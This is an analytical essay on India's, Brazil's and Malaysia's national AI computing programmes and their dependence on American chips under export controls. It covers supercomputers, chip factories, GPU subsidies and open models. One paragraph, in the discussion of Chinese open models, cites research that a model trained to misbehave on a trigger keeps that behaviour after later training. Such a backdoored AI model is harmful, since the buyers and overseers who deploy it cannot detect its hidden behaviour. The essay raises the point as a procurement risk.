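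Buyers in the five countries also have less certainty than either earlier rule offered. Under the four tiers, a civilian customer in Brazil knew that any computer below 10,000 MTOPS needed no licence. Under the 2025 rule, the same customer would have known that officials would normally approve a licence until Brazil reached its cap. A Brazilian company now has to apply for every advanced chip. If its application stays undecided for a year, a newer generation of chips will probably be on sale by the time it gets an answer, much as No. 1205 aged in Cray's factory while the agencies argued over the Bangalore sale.

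## National computing programmes today: India, Brazil and Malaysia

Indian buyers can currently import advanced AI chips without an American licence, while Brazilian and Malaysian buyers cannot. All three governments are nevertheless trying to build up computing capacity at home, and all cite sovereignty as a reason. Sovereignty can mean different things, because a state may own a data centre full of chips that it could not make and that run software written abroad. It therefore helps to look separately at chip design, chip manufacture, servers and networking, software, ownership of the data centres, and AI models.

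### India's public supercomputers

India's National Supercomputing Mission, the older of its two national programmes, serves universities and public laboratories. The government launched it in April 2015 with a budget of 45 billion rupees, then about $700 million. C-DAC, the laboratory that built PARAM, runs it with the Indian Institute of Science. By September 2026 they had installed 40 supercomputers with a combined speed of 68 petaflops, according to IANS's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Their combined speed is a little over half the peak speed of China's Sunway TaihuLight, a single machine from 2016.

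Most of the Indian machines are small and are on university campuses. *Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers* (2025), a written answer to parliament from the Department of Science and Technology, lists the first 37. Ten of them run at 838 teraflops each, and the Indian Institute of Science, which never received its Cray, has a 3.3-petaflop machine. The department counts more than 14,000 users at over 260 institutes.

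The mission has run late. According to the Deccan Herald, it aimed to install more than 70 supercomputers by 2025, totalling over 50 petaflops. In December 2025 it had 37, totalling about 39 petaflops. The government's press office, PIB, had also written of adding about 45 petaflops in 2024–25, but the machines listed in the parliamentary answer for 2024 and 2025 total only 13 petaflops. The mission passed its capacity target in 2026, probably because of a single 20-petaflops national facility that was then nearly ready. It is still far short of 70 machines, but this matters less because one large computer can run problems that several small ones cannot.

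Some published figures make the programme look much bigger. The parliamentary answer gives two speeds for C-DAC's national AI facility in Pune, 6.5 petaflops and 210 "AI" petaflops. Scientific simulations generally need 64-bit numbers, while AI programs can use much shorter ones, which the same chips process far faster. The 68 petaflops for the whole mission seems to be based on 64-bit calculations.

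### C-DAC's servers and processors

C-DAC designs the servers for its newest supercomputers, the PARAM Rudra series, and the Indian companies VVDN and Kaynes manufacture them. By December 2025 C-DAC had installed 6,000 of these servers, and another 1,500 were in production. It also developed the liquid cooling, the system software and a network called Trinetra. IMPRI's *National Supercomputing Mission (NSM) & High-Performance Computing in India* (2025) describes Trinetra as a three-stage project leading to links of 200 gigabits per second. India therefore makes more of the machine than in 1998, when C-DAC connected complete Sun servers, but the processors in the Rudra servers come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

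C-DAC has been developing its own processor, AUM. In 2023 Tom's Hardware reported that AUM would have up to 96 cores and could reach the market as early as 2024. The article described the supercomputing mission as an attempt to reduce India's exposure to export restrictions. But in July 2024 C-DAC was still announcing its design partners, the Indian company MosChip and Japan's Socionext. According to MosChip (2024), AUM would use Arm's Neoverse V2 cores, which are newer than the V1 cores in the 2023 plan. A 2026 MosChip web page, *Comprehensive Silicon Engineering Services for Next-Gen ASICs & SoCs*, still lists AUM as a project but gives no delivery date.

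The parliamentary answer of December 2025 does not mention AUM. It says officials were considering an Indian processor for the mission's second phase. Either the department did not count AUM, or it no longer expected the chip soon.

Even a finished AUM would depend on several other countries. The British company Arm designed the cores, Socionext is Japanese, and TSMC would make the chip in Taiwan on its 5-nanometre process. Under the new American rule for chip factories, C-DAC might also have to prove that AUM is not a controlled AI chip.

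When the partners were announced, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's electronics ministry, said the Indian share of the technology had passed 50 per cent, counting servers, networks and system software. He did not explain how officials had measured this. The share would probably be lower by cost, because the imported processors are among the most expensive parts.

C-DAC has had more success with small processors. PIB's *DHRUV64* (2025) announced a two-core, 1-gigahertz chip suitable for cars, telecoms equipment and industrial machinery. It uses RISC-V, an open set of instructions that anyone can use without paying for a licence, so no foreign company can withdraw permission. The Malaysian factory Silterra made the first chip in the series, and a state laboratory in Mohali, in northern India, made the second. Designing these chips gives Indian designers useful practice, but the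 chips are much too slow for a modern supercomputer.

The government now wants an Indian graphics processor (GPU). In November 2026 Krishnan gave a target of about 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. AUM's history suggests the GPU will take longer.

### India's chip factories

Around 1990, India's defence laboratory designed an arithmetic chip, ANUCO, but had to wait for a foreign factory to make it. India is now spending far more on chips than on computers. In July 2026 the cabinet approved 1.275 trillion rupees for Semicon 2.0, a scheme to support chip design and manufacturing, according to IANS's *Centre approves 'Semicon 2.0' with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay* (2026). That is more than 12 times the budget of the country's AI programme.

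An earlier scheme had approved 12 projects. Nine of them package chips, one makes displays, one will make silicon carbide devices for power electronics, and only one is a conventional silicon chip factory. Five of the 12 were in commercial production by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026).

The silicon factory belongs to the Tata group, which had publicly promised a 28-nanometre process. Hsiao (2026), in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, reports that it will start with a 90-nanometre process, which is decades old. A smaller number generally means that more transistors fit on a chip. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, while Intel's 90-nanometre Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million on 112 square millimetres. At the Pentium's density, 80 billion transistors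 would need:

80,000 million ÷ (125 million ÷ 112) = about 72,000 square millimetres.

That is slightly more than one 300-millimetre wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory normally cuts dozens of H100s. Tata's factory can make chips for cars and household appliances but cannot supply an AI data centre.

Indian engineers can design chips that are too advanced for India's own factories to make. IANS's *India building domestic capabilities from chip design to indigenous AI models* (2026) cites an official factsheet that mentions working Indian-designed chips at 12 nanometres, which a foreign factory must have made.

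### The IndiaAI Mission

India's second programme, the IndiaAI Mission, helps startups and researchers get access to GPUs. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. Private companies bid to supply most of the mission's computing as GPU time, and the government pays part of the hourly price instead of buying the chips.

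Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports 14 successful bidders, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. In the first round, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 GPUs, of which 12,896 were Nvidia H100s. By August 2026 the total had passed 38,000, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). Even if all were H100s, they would have fitted under the cap of about 50,000 per country that the Biden administration planned for 2025–2027.

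The chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. Having five suppliers helps India get a good price, but all five are American, so this variety would offer little protection if the United States began to require licences for chip exports to India.

After three rounds of bidding, the lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees per GPU-hour, and about 140 for an H100. Users pay about 65 rupees, or roughly 70 US cents. Even at this very low price, the government has had trouble finding enough users. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that officials had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects. All 38,000 GPUs together would deliver that many hours in about ten days.

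This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Some of the GPUs may not have been installed yet, and ANI separately lists the 20 Indian AI models that the mission supports, so the total may leave out their much larger allocations. But a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

As one of its two responses, the government will encourage the companies to rent spare GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial prices. Indian operators that do this will have to check who their customers are, because of the new American limit on computing power supplied to Chinese companies.

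The government also plans to add 10,000 GPUs and buy five years of their time in advance. At the average bid of 115 rupees, buying every hour would cost:

10,000 × 5 × 8,760 hours × 115 rupees = about 50 billion rupees.

That is nearly half of the mission's whole budget, although users would pay some of it back. The new contracts also move the risk of losing money on idle or outdated GPUs from the companies that own them to the state. The government will have paid for the hours whether or not anyone wants them in 2031.

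### Indian models and American software

The mission's best-known result is a language model from the Indian company Sarvam AI with 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Sarvam trained it on the mission's GPUs, focused on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, and released it in March 2026 for others to download and modify. The Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, a policy paper written from an Indian perspective, calls it the first Indian model of its size trained from scratch rather than adapted from a foreign one, but accepts that it does not match the leading foreign models.

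The government was due to receive 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for the subsidised computing, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's valuation of $1.5 billion.

C-DAC wrote its own programming environment for the first PARAM, but Indian AI engineers now mostly use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Takshashila points out that this gives them skills they can sell anywhere in the world but ties their programs to one company's chips. It recommends funding open-source software that lets the same AI program run on different makers' processors. This would cost far less than a chip factory, and C-DAC's long experience in moving programs between processors would help.

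### Brazil

Brazil once reserved part of its computer market for domestic firms, but it now depends on foreign suppliers for the central parts of its AI programme. In July 2024 the government published an AI plan worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) running to 2028. One aim was to have one of the world's five fastest supercomputers. Brazil's main public research supercomputer, Santos Dumont, came from the French company now called Eviden and uses American processors. A much larger machine would almost certainly need American processors too, and so would need an American licence.

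Brazil has little chip manufacturing of its own to replace imports. Ceitec, a state company in Porto Alegre, made simple chips for uses such as tagging cattle. President Bolsonaro's government began to close it, but President Lula's government reversed the decision in 2023. Ceitec's technology is much older than even Tata's 90-nanometre process.

The Brazilian state has more control over data centres. Serpro, the government's computing company, runs a cloud service for public bodies in its own buildings, using technology from foreign cloud companies. This keeps official data under Brazilian management, but Serpro still needs those companies for updates. In September 2025 the government offered tax relief on equipment to data-centre operators that reserved part of their capacity for the Brazilian market. That could help local customers even when a foreign company owns the data centre.

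Brazilian companies have also trained language models. Maritaca AI produced its first Sabiá models by further training existing models, including Meta's LLaMA, on Portuguese text. This takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch.

### Malaysia

Malaysia's large chip industry mostly does packaging and testing, the last stages of production. Its factories, many of them foreign-owned, do about 13 per cent of the world's total. Silterra uses older processes to make chips, including the first of C-DAC's small processors. In March 2025 the government agreed to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training, so that Malaysian companies could develop their own products. That August the local company SkyeChip presented a small AI processor for devices such as cameras and industrial equipment.

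Most of Malaysia's large data centres belong to foreign companies. The main local exception is YTL, which has built an AI data centre in Johor with Nvidia chips and used it to develop a Malay-language model called ILMU. The new American rule puts YTL at a disadvantage against American cloud companies operating nearby.

| Layer | India | Brazil | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Small processors; AUM unfinished | Simple chips | Small AI chip; designs licensed from Arm |
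| Chip manufacture | Packaging; first large factory to start at 90 nanometres | Very limited, old processes | Packaging and testing; older processes |
| Servers and networking | Designed and assembled in India, with American processors | Mostly imported | Mostly imported or assembled from foreign designs |
| Software | Own supercomputer software; CUDA for AI | Mostly foreign | Mostly foreign |
| Data-centre ownership | Indian companies and public laboratories | State and private, with foreign projects | Mostly foreign, with YTL as an exception |
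| Models | Sarvam, trained from scratch | Sabiá, first versions built on foreign models | ILMU |

India has the most complete programme of the three. But none of these countries can make the processors, and the other layers of a computing programme are of limited use without them.

### Why C-DAC's method of 1988 no longer works

C-DAC could build a fast computer because the American threshold applied to complete machines, not their parts. It could buy 256 transputers and do the difficult work of connecting them in Pune.

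The United States now controls the AI processor itself. The strictest rules begin at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 per chip, and an H100 has 15,840. India's skill in designing servers and networks is still valuable, but it cannot replace chips that suppliers are not allowed to ship.

A country without a licence could still try C-DAC's method with weaker chips. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has a rating of 4,992, just over the limit, but the V100 of 2017 is below it at about 2,000. By this measure, replacing 1,000 H100s would take about 8,000 V100s, which would use more than three times as much electricity. Nvidia has also long since moved on to newer products.

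A manufacturer could also design a new chip rated just below 4,800, but few companies would find it worth making. To pass the separate test for performance density, the chip would have to be about 810 square millimetres, as large as an H100, but it would have less than a third of the H100's rating.

The extra chips also have to exchange data. When several groups of processors train copies of one model, they must regularly combine the corrections each group calculates. For a model of Sarvam's size, with two bytes for each of 105 billion parameters, a full set of corrections takes up 210 gigabytes. One 200-gigabit Trinetra link carries 25 gigabytes a second, so sending the set once would take more than eight seconds. Engineers can use many links at once and send data while the processors are calculating, but the problem grows when many slow chips replace a few fast ones. PARAM's users had the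 same difficulty with messages between transputers.

Weaker chips are more practical for running a finished model, since each small group of chips can serve different users without exchanging data with the others. They could therefore keep a country's AI services running after a denial, but they would be poorly suited to training new models.

### Chinese chips

Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier, but Malaysia's experience shows that buying from it is awkward. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors. The government withdrew the statement within a day or so, and the trade ministry called the project private. The US government had warned the same month that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. Malaysia depends on Nvidia for most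 of its computing, so it had little reason to risk its access to Nvidia's chips for 3,000 of Huawei's.

Takshashila expects India's government to avoid Huawei's Ascend chips, just as it kept Huawei out of the country's 5G networks, because it does not want to depend on hardware from a rival country. Huawei also struggles to make enough chips for China. Chinese chips may be more attractive to Brazil, which has no comparable conflict with Beijing, but Brazil would face the same American warning and the same shortage.

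### Renting and open models

Renting is the easiest way to get more computing power. A Brazilian company can use GPUs in an American company's data centre in São Paulo or Virginia without applying for a licence. It pays only for the hours it needs and never owns an outdated chip. But the supplier can raise the price or end the service, and a government may not want to put military or medical data on the supplier's machines. The weather forecasters in New Delhi also used their Cray through a queue that somebody else controlled, though a commercial cloud is much less intrusive.

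Open models reduce the computing a country needs. Takshashila notes that Indian companies can download Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen and run them on any suitable hardware, including American chips. Chip export controls cannot remove a model already on an Indian server. Takshashila therefore argues that India should refuse to join any coalition that tries to restrict open models.

Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. If each parameter of Sarvam's model takes up one byte, the model needs about 105 gigabytes of memory. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes between them, which leaves some room for the user's text and intermediate results. A ministry with a modest number of users could therefore run the model on a single server.

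Takshashila would not use Chinese models for defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure. Researchers have found that a model trained to misbehave in response to a particular trigger can still do so after later training, and an Indian buyer cannot inspect everything the original developer did. The risk is probably acceptable for a shop's customer service.

More efficient training helps too, but everyone can use a method once its inventor publishes it. A company with 100,000 GPUs can apply the same improvement as one with 1,000, so efficiency makes a small programme more useful without necessarily helping it catch up.

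### The argument over public spending

Takshashila argues for national capacity mainly on the grounds that India's access to American computing depends on current American policy. The United States proposed a cap on India's chips in January 2025 and dropped it within months. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip supply, but membership does not guarantee a set number of chips. Takshashila reasons that a supplier without competitors has less incentive to offer reliable access on fair terms.

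National programmes can improve a country's bargaining position only if they give it a real alternative. PARAM gave India one, at least for some kinds of work, during the last year of the Bangalore negotiations. AUM and the planned GPU do not yet exist, so they add little to India's position. India's large market and its usefulness to Washington as a partner against China probably count for more.

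If the United States stopped sales tomorrow, the GPUs already in India would keep working, and engineers would have a few years to find a substitute. Nishant Sahdev, who thinks the IndiaAI Mission spends its money badly, estimates that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. GPUs with that lifespan would help India through a temporary dispute but would not make it independent.

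The argument that national programmes train people is better supported. India's supercomputing mission has trained 27,500 people, according to the Department of Science and Technology, and G. Venkataraman, who led the PACE project, defended India's early parallel computers for the same reason. But a country can train programmers on rented machines. It needs its own projects mainly to train people who can design processors, servers and networks, and those projects get much less attention than GPU counts.

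Sahdev objects that the government is subsidising computing, which is getting cheaper anyway as companies around the world compete to reduce the cost of a given amount of AI work. He cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of Takshashila, which found that these subsidies take over 40 per cent of the IndiaAI budget. Nobody else has as much reason as India to collect good data in its 22 officially recognised languages and hundreds of others, so Sahdev would spend more of the money on collecting it.

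This is a good argument against buying large amounts of GPU time years in advance, especially when the existing GPUs lack users. It is a weaker argument against having any national capacity, because a falling world price does not help a buyer who cannot get a licence. It also understates how much the two kinds of spending depend on each other, since Sarvam needed both Indian-language text and many GPUs to train its model.

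Takshashila also argues that controlling every layer is neither achievable nor desirable. It would limit sovereign systems to military AI, intelligence analysis and protecting critical infrastructure, and would adapt open models for them instead of training the most advanced ones from scratch. That seems the most sensible use of a limited budget. This approach would need far fewer than 38,000 GPUs, but the state would have to own and run them, since a private operator that rents to customers worldwide is poorly suited to military work.

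India may already be buying something close to this. ANI reports that the mission has ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, the system is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s, enough to adapt and run models of Sarvam's size for many government users at once.
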